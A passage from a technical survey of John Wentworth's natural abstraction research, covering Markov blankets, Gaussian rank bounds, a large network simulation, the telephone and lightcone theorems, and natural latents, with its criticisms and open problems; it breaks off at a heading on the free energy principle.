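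The same reasoning covers someone who has an idea, forgets it and has it again a month later. Whatever prompted the idea the second time, such as the same evidence or habits of thought, persisted through the month and so belongs to the blanket. This answer keeps the theorem true but makes it harder to apply, because an investigator can only show that information has disappeared by ruling out every place where a trace could remain, including places far from the path the message seemed to take.

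## How much information gets past a blanket

A sphere one metre in radius around a toaster cuts through roughly $10^{18}$ air molecules, even if we count only a layer one molecule thick. The blanket at that distance includes the states of all of them, and a blanket at two metres includes four times as many. Someone with a thermometer across the kitchen may be able to use only one number, the temperature.

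The blanket is the full set of variables through which information about the toaster must pass. The summary is the part of the blanket's information that matters for a chosen target farther out. They are easy to confuse because a blanket screens off its inside from everything outside, so the whole blanket is also a valid summary for any outside target, though usually a larger one than necessary. We can find a structural blanket from a graph's arrows alone, but a summary also depends on the target and the probabilities. In the earlier chain, where $C$ depends only on whether $B$ is odd or even, the blanket is $B$ and the summary is its parity.

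The natural abstraction hypothesis requires small summaries, but blankets guarantee only that a summary never has to contain more information than the smallest blanket between the two places. When the variables are Gaussian, this means the summary needs no more dimensions than that blanket has.

### The rank bound for Gaussian variables

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two groups of variables with a joint normal distribution, and let $\Sigma_{XY}$ be the matrix of covariances between each variable in $X$ and each variable in $Y$. Once we know a third group $B$, the covariance that remains between $X$ and $Y$ is

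$$\Sigma_{XY}-\Sigma_{XB}\,\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{BY}.$$

The second term is the covariance between the best predictions of $X$ and $Y$ from $B$. If $B$ is a blanket between $X$ and $Y$, nothing remains, so

$$\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XB}\,\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{BY}.$$

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. The rank of a product of matrices can't exceed the rank of any of its factors, and the middle factor here has one row for each variable in $B$. The rank of $\Sigma_{XY}$ is therefore at most the number of variables in the smallest blanket.

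This rank is also the number of dimensions in the summary. For variables with mean zero, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X=x$ is $\Sigma_{YX}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}x$, and the uncertainty around it is the same for every $x$. If $\Sigma_{YX}$ has rank $r$, we can compute the prediction from $r$ weighted sums of the variables in $X$, and those sums are the summary. A summary of $Y$ for predicting $X$ has the same number of dimensions, because transposing a matrix doesn't change its rank.

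For example, let $B$ be the temperature of a greenhouse, in units that give it a variance of 1. Three sensors respond to it with strengths 1, 2 and 3, and two plants with strengths 2 and 5, all with independent noise of variance 1. The covariances between sensors and plants are

$$\Sigma_{XY}=\begin{pmatrix}2&5\\4&10\\6&15\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is one. The single sum $X_1+2X_2+3X_3$ contains all the information in the sensor readings about the plants. If the noise variance of the third sensor rises to 9, this matrix stays the same, but the best sum becomes $X_1+2X_2+\tfrac13X_3$. The covariances between the two groups determine how many sums the summary needs, but finding those sums also requires the covariances within $X$.

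How close the rank comes to the bound depends on the graph. Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma (2008) prove in *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models* that in an undirected graph the rank equals the size of the smallest separating set for almost every choice of weights. In a directed graph, the rank can be smaller than the size of the smallest blanket. Suppose two variables in $X$ and one in $Y$ have arrows into a node $c$, and $c$ has arrows to two other variables in $Y$. Knowing $c$ makes its causes dependent, so $c$ alone is not a blanket, and the smallest blanket has two variables. But the rank is one, because $X$ is uncorrelated with the cause of $c$ in $Y$ and affects the other two variables in $Y$ only through $c$.

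The bound is strongest in one dimension. If variables are arranged in a line and each interacts directly with only the nearest $p$ on either side, any $p$ consecutive variables form a blanket. The inverse of the covariance matrix then has non-zero entries only in a band around its diagonal. *The Inverse of a Nearly Banded Matrix* (2008) shows that covariances between the two ends of such a line have rank at most $p$, so a longer line doesn't need a larger summary. In a plane, however, the blanket around a patch grows with the patch's radius, and in space it grows with the square of the radius, so if summaries stay small there, the graph alone can't explain why.

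Noise can make a signal negligible without eliminating it completely. Suppose two independent Gaussian signals cross the same series of blankets. At each step, the first keeps 99% of its correlation with its original value, and the second keeps 90%. After 50 steps, the correlations are 0.61 and 0.005. The correlation matrix between the original and final signals still has rank two, but the first signal contains 0.33 bits about its original value and the second only 0.00002. An observer who tolerates a tiny error can ignore the second signal.

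### A simulated world of 50,000 variables

*Computing Natural Abstractions* describes a 2021 simulation in which Wentworth tested whether small summaries arise in a large network. Finding exact summaries in an arbitrary network is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems that nobody expects to solve efficiently. But finding them takes only standard matrix operations when the variables are Gaussian and their relationships are linear. Wentworth pictured the network as a solid object whose pieces push and pull on one another elastically while heat jostles them.

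The network had 50,000 nodes on a Delaunay triangulation, a planar mesh that joins scattered points into triangles so that each point is linked only to points around it. Each node was a weighted sum of its parents plus independent Gaussian noise, and Wentworth drew the weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. He then picked three distant neighbourhoods of about 110 nodes each, the first two containing 109 and 129.

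He measured the summary by computing the covariance matrix between two neighbourhoods and taking its singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece pairs a direction in one neighbourhood (a set of weights on its variables) with a direction in the other. The singular values are the sizes of the pieces, and the number of non-zero singular values is the rank of the matrix. The largest singular values were as follows.

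| Position | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.0\times10^{5}$ | $7.5\times10^{11}$ |
| 2 | 122 | $5.9\times10^{10}$ |
| 3 | 0.19 | $2.5\times10^{8}$ |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 2,239 |
| 5 | 0.00020 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 0.000011 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.0000053 | 0.10 |
| 8 | $4.9\times10^{-10}$ | 0.018 |
| 9 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.00059 |

Wentworth counted at most seven non-zero values for the first pair and eight for the second. He thought the true number was probably about three in both cases, because the rest could be rounding errors. So a handful of numbers seemed to contain all the information that more than a hundred variables gave about a distant neighbourhood.

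The summary's content was also similar for both targets. The first two directions in neighbourhood 1 hardly changed when Wentworth replaced neighbourhood 2 with neighbourhood 3, and each correlated at about 0.996 with its counterpart. The next few correlations were still large, and the rest faded to noise level. Other runs gave summaries of two, four or five dimensions, and the number of matching directions varied too. The method failed mainly when the randomly chosen neighbourhoods overlapped or were very close together.

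Wentworth also checked whether he had simply rediscovered the Markov blanket. The variables on a neighbourhood's boundary form a blanket that is the same for every target, which could explain why the summary doesn't change with the target either, but there are too many of them to be the summary. For comparison, a hexagonal patch of 127 nodes in a regular triangular mesh has 36 on its rim. When Wentworth kept the centre of a neighbourhood fixed and increased its radius, the number of boundary variables grew while the summary's size stayed flat.

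Wentworth repeated the experiment on Erdős–Rényi random graphs, which link every pair of nodes with the same probability and so have no spatial structure. Any two nodes are only a few steps apart, so he expected poor results. The summaries grew to about 10 or 12 dimensions, still far fewer than the number of variables, but their directions matched only some of the time. He considers the mesh a better model of the physical world, where even social networks form local clusters.

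### What the simulation leaves uncertain

Wentworth set the network's weights at the boundary between two regimes. When the weights are small, noise erases all information over a distance, and when they are large, the whole network moves almost as one variable. Summaries are small in both regimes, but for uninteresting reasons. He argued that if small summaries appear at the boundary, they should appear everywhere. This is plausible, since distant parts of a system tend to share the most varied information near such a transition, but he did not report results for a range of weights.

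The count of about three also depends on the cut-off for numerical error. Wentworth trusts a singular value only if it is more than about $10^{-8}$ times the largest one, which is roughly the precision he expects from the computation. By this rule, a value of 0.19 counts as real for the first pair of neighbourhoods, but 2,239 counts as possible error for the second. The rule may help keep the summary about the same size as the neighbourhood grows, because a larger neighbourhood can have a larger first singular value, which raises the cut-off. Since Sullivant and colleagues' theorem puts the exact rank at its maximum for almost all weights, the later values are probably small rather than zero, unless the mesh contained a bottleneck.

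A small covariance can also hide a strong relationship. Suppose two variables with standard deviations of a million have a correlation of 0.5, while two others with standard deviations of 40 have a correlation of 0.99. Their covariances are $5\times10^{11}$ and 1,584, so the second pair falls below the cut-off. But it shares 2.8 bits of information, and the first pair shares only 0.2. To avoid this, we can first rescale each neighbourhood so that every direction in it has a variance of 1. The singular values are then correlations $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1, and they determine the mutual information:

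$$I(X;Y)=-\tfrac12\sum_i\log_2(1-\rho_i^2).$$

The number of values that are not exactly zero is unchanged, but a cut-off now discards the directions with the least information instead of those with the smallest scale.

Scale also affects the matching directions. One reader of *Computing Natural Abstractions* asked whether principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a neighbourhood varies most, would give the same summary. Wentworth expected roughly the same summary if the neighbourhood was large enough to have distant parts of its own, because information that travels far within a neighbourhood is also likely to travel beyond it. But if one or two directions account for nearly all the variance in neighbourhood 1, its covariances with any target are likely to point along them. The correlation of 0.996 may therefore partly reflect the neighbourhood's own variation rather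 than what the two targets share. Rescaling the data would help to separate the two explanations.

Another reader doubted that, in two or three dimensions, the summary would stay the same size as the neighbourhood grows. It did on Wentworth's two-dimensional mesh, but he did not report a test in three dimensions. When asked a similar question, he pointed to the random graphs, which can be thought of as high-dimensional and had still given fairly small summaries. Those results support small summaries in higher dimensions, but they don't establish whether the size stays constant as the neighbourhood grows.

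The slides for Topos Institute's talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, which has the same singular values, present low dimension as an empirical finding and add that "we can pick the chunks" of the world to make it true. This is weaker than claiming that any two distant chunks interact through a few numbers.

### Why linear approximations fail for chaos

Wentworth hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating them as linear over small regions. In the project update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reports that this "ran straight into a brick wall". A chaotic system eventually returns very close to its starting state after a long loop through other states. What happens on that loop determines which information survives, but a linear approximation around the starting state leaves the loop out.

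Suppose the angle of a pointer on a dial doubles at every step, with a small random error added each time. Within any small range of angles, this looks like an ordinary number that keeps doubling. If it were one, we could divide the value after $n$ steps by $2^n$ to recover the start with an error at most 0.58 times as large as the error of a single step, since later errors shrink more in the division. But the pointer wraps around the dial, so two starting angles half a turn apart lead to the same place after one step. Repeated doubling, wrapping and noise eventually erase all information about the start, even though the linear approximation is the same as for the ordinary number.

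Local measurements can still show how quickly nearby paths separate, but Wentworth needed to know which information chaos would destroy, so he gave up the linear approach. He turned to the conserved quantities that physicists use to describe gases. He had already found that perfectly conserved information requires a deterministic constraint, but had set the result aside because it seemed to apply only to systems without randomness. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested blankets, he realised that mutual information must level off as it passes through them. He combined the two ideas to get the telephone theorem. Part of its appeal was that finding a constraint means solving equations, which is usually easier than adding up probabilities over an enormous number of possible states.

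### The theorem does not limit dimension

The telephone theorem applies to chaotic systems, but it does not bound the size of the summary. If a million independent bits pass perfectly from blanket to blanket, the limiting summary contains all of them.

Wentworth nevertheless wrote, after proving the theorem, that his claim about low-dimensional summaries was "now basically proven", though he noted that he had not yet addressed dimension. *Natural Abstractions* objects that low dimension is what the claim is about. In reply, Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. He had relied on examples from physics to treat deterministic constraints as if they implied low dimension, and he now thought this was arguably false in general. A gas has only a few conserved quantities, but this need not hold for other systems.

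A limit on surviving information would help. The formula for mutual information implies that two Gaussian regions that share two bits can have at most one pair of directions with a correlation of 0.9 or more, and at most 275 with a correlation of 0.1 or more. To use such a limit, someone would have to show from a system's physics how little information gets through. *Natural Abstractions* recommends looking for empirical evidence of low dimension, since some mathematically possible worlds clearly aren't low-dimensional.

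Outside the linear case, it's not clear what dimension should mean. We can pack the numbers 0.135… and 0.246… into the single number 0.123456… by alternating their digits, and the same trick works for any finite list of numbers. So if we allow arbitrary functions, every summary is one-dimensional. Chan, Lang and Jenner make a related criticism with an example from cryptography, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, but in a form nobody can use. Two minds could therefore have the same information about a tree, but in concepts that nobody could translate from one mind to the other. Wentworth agreed that his results did not yet cover how minds represent their summaries.

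### Summaries at finite distances

Even if the information that survives at infinite distance is low-dimensional, that would not explain concepts that matter only within some range, like the gear's rotation. *Natural Abstractions* asks whether such concepts belong to clearly separate levels or whether the useful summary changes smoothly with distance.

Information can decline with or without plateaus. Suppose a message has three bits, which flip at each step with probabilities of 0.1, 0.0001 and 0.0000001. After 20 steps the first bit is nearly useless, and the message contains 1.98 bits of information about the original. At 100 steps it still contains 1.92. The second bit then gradually fades, and between 30,000 and 100,000 steps the total falls only from 0.97 to 0.92 bits. An observer between 20 and 100 steps away could therefore summarize the message by its last two bits, and one between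 30,000 and 100,000 steps away by its last bit alone. But if the message had many more bits, with flip probabilities spread evenly between these extremes, the information would decline without such plateaus, and there would be no natural cutoff for which bits to include in a summary. The telephone theorem holds in both cases, and the limit is zero in both.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had pursued a similar idea, raised a harsher version of this criticism in 2023. He examined a related theorem of Wentworth's about large collections of variables, hoping to learn something about everyday concepts such as windows. But the theorem requires infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows. Soares also constructed an infinite example in which the mutual information in the limit differed from the limit of the mutual information in finite versions.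 He contrasted this with physics, where people often use formulas that work well for finite approximations even if they break down at infinity. He liked Wentworth's intuitions but thought Wentworth had oversold the mathematics.

The second of these problems does not affect a chain of blankets with finite information about its start, where the information levels off at exactly the amount in the limiting posterior. The first does, since the theorem doesn't identify a useful summary at any given distance. Wentworth accepted that the theory needs finite approximations, and said he had underestimated how hard they would be to obtain. He had kept his proofs informal partly because he did not want to polish infinite versions he expected to replace. Erik Jenner replied that most of the work would be turning the ideas into non-trivial finite statements.

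Wentworth (2023) later gave an example of a finite answer in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*. He placed two clusters of particles at random in separate cubes, the second shifted by two side lengths along each axis. One cluster had 500 particles and the other had 450. He calculated how the gravitational potential at each particle in one cluster would respond to small movements of every particle in the other, and took the singular values of the resulting matrix.

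They fell in steps. A handful of directions captured the response to within roughly 14%, and adding a few more made little difference until there were enough to reach the next step. After about 120 directions, out of 1,500 coordinates, only numerical error remained. The steps probably correspond to the terms physicists use to approximate the pull of a distant cluster: three numbers for its centre of mass, five more for how stretched it is, seven for the next correction, and so on. The centre of mass would be enough if the clusters were much farther apart, but there might be no small summary if they overlapped.

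So the size of the summary depends on the distance and the precision the observer wants, but in this system certain levels of precision are natural stopping points. Wentworth warns that the test won't work for chaotic systems, where the response to small changes usually grows without limit, or for discrete ones, where there are no small changes to measure.

### Fixed targets and receding blankets

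The telephone theorem is also an awkward basis for a theory of concepts. It fixes the target $M_0$, the toaster in the earlier example, and describes what information about it remains in ever more distant blankets. The summary $f_n(M_n)$ is therefore a function of the distant air, whereas a concept of a toaster should be a function of the toaster's state that helps to predict distant things. An early commenter on the theorem pointed out that it doesn't show we can throw away details of a nearby object when predicting things far away.

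An exact summary may have to keep everything. In the earlier two-bit message, the noisy second bit slightly changes the probabilities of what even a very distant layer contains, so an exact summary of $M_0$ must always keep both bits. But dropping the second bit loses only 0.008 bits of information about the tenth layer, and even less about later ones.

This suggests a general answer for a single sequence of blankets. Let $L$ be the amount of information about $M_0$ that survives in the limit, and suppose that $M_0$ and $M_1$ share a finite amount. Take the summary of $M_0$ that keeps only what it reveals about the limit $f_\infty$. This summary shares at least $L$ with every layer, because each layer, together with the later ones it screens off from the start, determines $f_\infty$. What it misses about layer $n$ is therefore at most

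$$I(M_0;M_n)-L,$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. So one summary of the nearby object works for all sufficiently distant layers in the sequence, with an error as small as we like. It could still be as complicated as the object itself.

The argument doesn't cover targets in different directions, such as two houses that receive different broadcasts from the same source. In the simulation, Wentworth changed the target while keeping the nearby object fixed, and found nearly the same two leading directions each time. If that result holds after rescaling, it will be better evidence than the theorem is that a single summary can serve many distant observers.

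## Summaries that do not depend on where the blanket is drawn

The summary in the telephone theorem depends on the chosen sequence of blankets. In the house with two antennas, one sequence gives *The Simpsons* as the summary and another gives the occupants' heart rates, so two minds that chose different sequences could form different concepts of the same house.

Wentworth has tried two ways to avoid choosing where to draw the blankets. One is to look for redundant information, which a system still contains after losing any single variable. The other is to look for a natural latent, a variable that accounts for everything two parts of a system have in common and that an observer can determine from either part alone. Both approaches avoid the need for a sequence of blankets but still require someone to divide the world into variables.

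### Resampling and redundant information

Suppose we erase one variable in a system and draw a new value for it from its distribution given all the other variables, then do the same to another variable, and so on. This soon destroys information that only one variable contains, but the rest of the system can restore any information it also contains. Statisticians use this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. Wentworth uses it to define redundant information. *Natural Abstractions* gives the amount of redundant information as the mutual information $I(X^0;X^\infty)$, where $X^0$ is the original system and $X^\infty$ is the state that the procedure converges to.

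The simplest example has two variables, a fair coin flip and a written record of it, which are redrawn in turn, each based on the current value of the other. If the record is always right, each variable determines the other, so one bit of information about the original pair survives every redraw. If the record is wrong one time in ten, the first redraw still leaves one bit, but each later redraw copies that bit with a 10% chance of error. After eleven redraws, the bit has been copied ten times and only 0.008 bits of information remain.

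In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, no information survives resampling indefinitely. Wentworth's example is a stick that someone has measured $N$ times, with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. Each round of resampling redraws the length from the measurements, then all the measurements from the length. The average measurement drifts by about $\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$ per round. With 10,000 measurements and errors of 1 mm, it drifts about 0.14 mm in 100 rounds and 1.4 mm in 10,000. Information about the original length is preserved if we let the number of measurements go to infinity first, but lost if we let the number of rounds do so first. Wentworth left open which limit to take first.

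Information can also survive resampling without being in any single variable. In the staircase lamp example, any two of the three variables (the two switches and the lamp) determine the third, so redrawing one at a time changes nothing and both bits survive. Yet no variable alone carries any information about either of the others. *Natural Abstractions* suggests redrawing several variables at a time, so that only information present in many places survives. In the lamp example, redrawing different pairs of variables soon erases both bits.

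### Why telephone-style summaries should survive resampling

Suppose that the blankets in a nested sequence share no variables and that each one exactly determines the same summary. Any variable we redraw belongs to at most one blanket. The other blankets keep their values and still determine the summary, so the new value has to be consistent with it. The summary therefore doesn't change, and the same argument applies to any other such sequence of blankets. If this is right, redundant information contains every telephone-style summary, including *The Simpsons* and the heart rates.

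*Natural Abstractions* presents this as an informal theorem and warns that it may not be provable. One difficulty is that the telephone theorem guarantees agreement between blankets only in the limit. In Wentworth's tree of strings, no two layers have exactly the same average length, so each redraw can shift the averages slightly, and infinitely many redraws might erase the original length.

Wentworth also claimed that variables far apart in the graph are independent given the redundant information. If they were not, the redundant information might contain the summaries but miss other connections between distant variables. His argument relied on a factorisation theorem, according to which fixing the redundant information leaves each variable interacting directly only with its neighbours in the original graph. *Natural Abstractions* reports that Wentworth now considers his proof of that theorem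 incorrect. He had also hoped to use the theorem to show that the variables follow a particularly simple family of distributions, but came to think there was an 80% chance that this was false.

A small example shows how the factorisation can fail. Six lamps stand in a ring, each red, green or blue. Neighbours always differ in colour, and all permitted colourings are equally likely. Suppose two opposite lamps are red. The pair of lamps on each side must then be either green–blue or blue–green, read clockwise. The two sides are independent because the red lamps form a blanket between them.

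Suppose we now redraw one lamp at a time. A lamp can change colour only if its two neighbours match. No such change alters the number of times the colours run through red, green and blue in a clockwise circuit (counting runs in the opposite order as negative), so this number is redundant information. If it is zero and one side reads green–blue, the other side must read blue–green. Fixing the redundant information therefore makes the two sides dependent, even though we know the colours of the lamps that separate them. The example rules out this way of proving the claim about distant variables. It does not refute the claim itself, because small, distant patches of a very long ring would still be nearly independent.

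### The lightcone theorem

Wentworth's later lightcone theorem needs neither infinite limits nor the factorisation theorem. The construction starts with a state $X^0$ drawn from the system's own distribution. Each step redraws a set of variables, no two of them adjacent in the graph (co-parents count as adjacent). Redrawing doesn't change the overall distribution, so the state after $T$ steps, $X^T$, has the same distribution as the original system. The theorem states that any groups of variables in $X^T$ that are at least $2T$ links apart are exactly independent given $X^0$.

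The proof relies on influence spreading at most one link per step, since each redrawn variable depends only on its neighbours. A variable's value after $T$ steps therefore depends only on $X^0$ and on random draws made fewer than $T$ links away. Two variables at least $2T$ links apart share none of these draws, so they are independent given $X^0$. The term "lightcone" comes from physics, where it means the region that a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach.

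Given $X^0$, distant parts of the system are independent of one another, and nobody has to choose a boundary. But $X^0$ has as many variables as the system. One reader objected that the theorem therefore lets us ignore only information that could never have mattered. Wentworth replied that resampling also erases much of the information in $X^0$. He proposed keeping only what $X^0$ reveals about $X^T$, which is the posterior $P(X^T\mid X^0)$.

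The number of steps, $T$, sets the scale of the summary. With $T=50$, variables 100 or more links apart are independent given the summary. A smaller $T$ keeps more detail and gives independence at shorter distances. This makes the lightcone theorem better suited than the telephone theorem to concepts that matter only within some range. Wentworth had not yet found a general way to approximate such summaries or write them compactly.

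### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the unknown bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable $\Lambda$ natural over the parts $X_1,\dots,X_n$ of a system if it satisfies mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the parts are independent given $\Lambda$:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid\lambda)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid\lambda).$$

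Redundancy means that we can recover $\Lambda$ even if any one part is missing. With two parts, each part alone must therefore determine $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell use a stricter condition for larger systems, requiring every single part to determine it:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_i)=0\quad\text{for every }i.$$

Both conditions have approximate versions. For redundancy, $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$ may be as large as some small $\epsilon$. For mediation, the requirement becomes

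$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P(\Lambda,X)\,\Big\|\,P(\Lambda)\prod_iP(X_i\mid\Lambda)\Big)\le\epsilon,$$

which for two parts is simply $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon$.

A standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Given the temperature, well-separated chunks of the gas are approximately independent (mediation), and the temperature can be estimated precisely from any large enough chunk (redundancy). Either condition alone is easy to satisfy. The complete state of the gas satisfies mediation but cannot be determined from any one chunk, while a constant satisfies redundancy but explains none of the dependence between chunks.

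An exact natural latent between two parts exists only if they are independent given some deterministic constraint between them. In the earlier two-bit message, the original and the copy one step later share the first bit exactly, but given that bit, their noisy second bits still share 0.53 bits of information, so there is no exact natural latent. After ten steps only 0.008 bits of this dependence remain, and the first bit is a natural latent to within that error. Wentworth and Lorell expect the same in any Markov chain whose state splits into a component that hardly changes over some period and another that becomes random in that time.

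Exact natural latents also connect the two approaches. If $\Lambda$ is determined by the remaining variables whenever any one variable is left out, resampling that variable leaves $\Lambda$ unchanged. An exact natural latent is therefore a function of the redundant information.

### Every blanket contains what its two sides share

Suppose that $B$ is a blanket between $X$ and $Y$, and that $f(X)=g(Y)$ always holds, so the two sides exactly share some quantity. Given $B$, $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and so are $f(X)$ and $g(Y)$. But these are the same variable, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Once we know $B$, therefore, $f(X)$ has only one possible value. In terms of information,

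$$H(f(X)\mid B)=I(f(X);g(Y)\mid B)\le I(X;Y\mid B)=0.$$

So every blanket between $X$ and $Y$ contains all the information that they exactly share, wherever we draw it.

Most blankets also contain a lot of other information. In the earlier chain $A\to B\to C$, let $B$ be the roll of a fair die, and let $A$ and $C$ each reveal only whether the roll is odd or even. The blanket $B$ satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because neither $A$ nor $C$ contains the other 1.58 bits of the roll. The natural latent is the parity. Likewise, a distant thermometer cannot reveal the state of every molecule in the air around a toaster.

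The derivation uses only the independence of $X$ and $Y$ given $B$, so it works for any mediator, even one that is not a set of nodes in a graph. Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is this general version, in which a latent that mediates between the parts determines every latent that is redundant across them. If the mediation error is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and each redundancy error is at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the remaining uncertainty is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$.

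They illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the more common side. She then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch predicts that median with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, because the two medians nearly always agree. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first median. This bound drops to 0.058 bits if we count the two redundancy errors separately, since the first batch's error is zero.

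A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other, so they contain the same information.

### Translation between two models

Wentworth and Lorell apply these results to two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may use different latent variables. Each agent's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, but she wants a guarantee that hers is a function of his. Their second theorem is that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

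If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's determines it, because his is a mediator. For the converse, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since nothing can depend on $X_1$ once we know it. He could also use $X_2$. Alice's latent has to be a function of his in both cases, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem guarantees translation in only one direction. In the die example, if Alice thinks in terms of odd and even while Bob keeps track of the exact number, Bob can work out what Alice means, but Alice can't reconstruct Bob's concept from her own. If both use natural latents, translation works both ways. The theorem doesn't limit how much computation the translation takes, so the earlier criticism about functions that are practically impossible to reverse still applies.

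With more than two parts, a single natural latent may not be enough. If the house with two antennas is one part and its two receivers are the others, the house shares *The Simpsons* with one receiver and the heart rates with the other, but nothing is common to all three. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) handles such cases by allowing a separate latent for each group of variables. In this example, it would put the programme in one latent and the heart rates in another. An ordinary natural latent is the special case in which only the whole group shares anything.

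### Replacing noisy natural latents with deterministic ones

The exact temperature of a gas does not quite satisfy the redundancy condition, because no finite chunk of the gas can determine every decimal place. Suppose two separate cubic millimetres of helium have the same temperature, within a ten-degree range near 300 kelvin. Each contains about $2.5\times10^{16}$ atoms, whose total energy gives the temperature to within about 1.6 millionths of a degree, so the two chunks share about 20 bits of information.

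One remedy is to weaken the condition. A latent satisfies the stochastic version of redundancy if, once we know one part, the other tells us almost nothing more about it:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)\le\epsilon,\qquad I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)\le\epsilon.$$

The latent may then contain noise that neither part reveals. Temperature meets this condition with an error of half a bit, which is the information gained from a second equally accurate measurement. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* develops the other remedy, which keeps the condition that each part almost determines the latent. In the helium example, we could round the temperature estimate from one chunk to the nearest 8 millionths of a degree. The other chunk then leaves about 0.7 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value, and the chunks still share about 0.5 bits of information once that value is known.

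In the exact case, a stochastic natural latent always has a deterministic counterpart. Suppose a mirror fogs and a person gets goose pimples exactly when the room is below some threshold temperature. We learn as much about the temperature from either observation as from both, but we can't determine it exactly. The deterministic latent is whether the room is below the threshold. In general, both parts must give the same posterior over $\Lambda$, so the posterior is a deterministic function of either part. Once we know the posterior, observing the parts gives no more information about $\Lambda$. Since the parts are independent given $\Lambda$, they must also be independent given the posterior alone.

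The approximate case took much longer to settle. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof in August 2025, but one of its steps was invalid, and Wentworth and Lorell announced that the problem was still open. A year later Lorell published a computer-checked proof, written with the help of language models. For any two variables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a fixed multiple of the total error of any stochastic latent. The total is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. The multiple was 1,771 in Lorell's proof. Others have since reduced it to 96 and shown that it can't be below 1.948. Another computer-checked proof covers any number of variables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

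A multiple of 96 is useful only when the errors are very small. The helium's temperature has a total error of one bit, so the theorem would allow a deterministic latent with an error of 96 bits, far more than the 20 bits the chunks share. Rounding has a total error of only about 1.2 bits. Lorell expects the true multiple to be close to 2, which would make the guarantee much more informative.

### Changing the variables

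Natural latents and redundant information still depend on how we divide a system into variables. We can learn little about a die's bias from a single roll, but if we group 1,000 rolls into two halves, we can estimate the bias well from either half. If we merge the halves into one variable, there is no second variable that could share its information. If we add an exact copy of a variable, all the information in that variable becomes redundant.

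*Natural Abstractions* gives a less artificial example of these changes, using two descriptions common in physics. Two particles on a line are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. We can make this precise by supposing that a fair coin flip places both near $+10$ cm or both near $-10$ cm, and that each then has an independent, normally distributed displacement with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Either position almost certainly reveals the coin flip, and the positions are independent given the flip. The coin flip is therefore a natural latent, and the positions share almost exactly one bit of information.

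We can also describe the same particles by their centre of mass and their separation. The centre of mass is the coin's $\pm10$ cm plus the average of the displacements. The separation is the difference between the displacements, and the coin has no effect on it. The average and difference of independent normal variables with equal variances are independent, so the new variables share no information. We can still infer the coin flip from the centre of mass, but not from the separation, so the flip is no longer redundant.

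Wentworth replies that changes of variables within a part don't matter. Replacing $X_1$ with any reversible function of $X_1$ leaves every entropy and mutual information in the definition of a natural latent unchanged. Redrawing small groups of variables together gives similar protection for redundant information. This reply works if both particles belong to the same part and we are looking for what that part shares with something else, but not if each particle is its own part, because the centre of mass mixes the two. Erik Jenner doubted that all reasonable changes of variables are local in Wentworth's sense. Physicists could equally describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it.

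The best reason to divide the system by location is probably that observers gain and lose information by place. If a screen hides one particle, someone who sees the other still knows how the coin landed. No ordinary obstacle hides the centre of mass and leaves the separation visible, because measuring either one requires information from both particles. Dividing the system by location therefore shows what an observer with a partial view can still work out, which a description by centre of mass and separation obscures. On this view, the locality of physics is still needed, but it determines the parts of the system rather than a sequence of blankets around one of them.

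This answer is weaker when the variables have no locations, as with the entries in a company's accounts. Wentworth and Lorell assume, rather than derive, that Alice and Bob agree on how to split their observations into $X_1$ and $X_2$. If Alice divides the two particles by position while Bob uses only the centre of mass and the separation, the theorem does not guarantee that Bob's latent will include the coin flip. His two variables are already independent, so he can explain them without a latent.

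## Markov blankets in the free energy principle and active inference

The free energy principle also begins by dividing a system into parts, but here the blanket is one of the parts. Wentworth can place a blanket anywhere in a system and asks what information passes through it, whereas Friston's blanket is the boundary of a specific thing, such as a cell. The principle treats the inside of the thing as inferring what lies outside.

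### The particular partition

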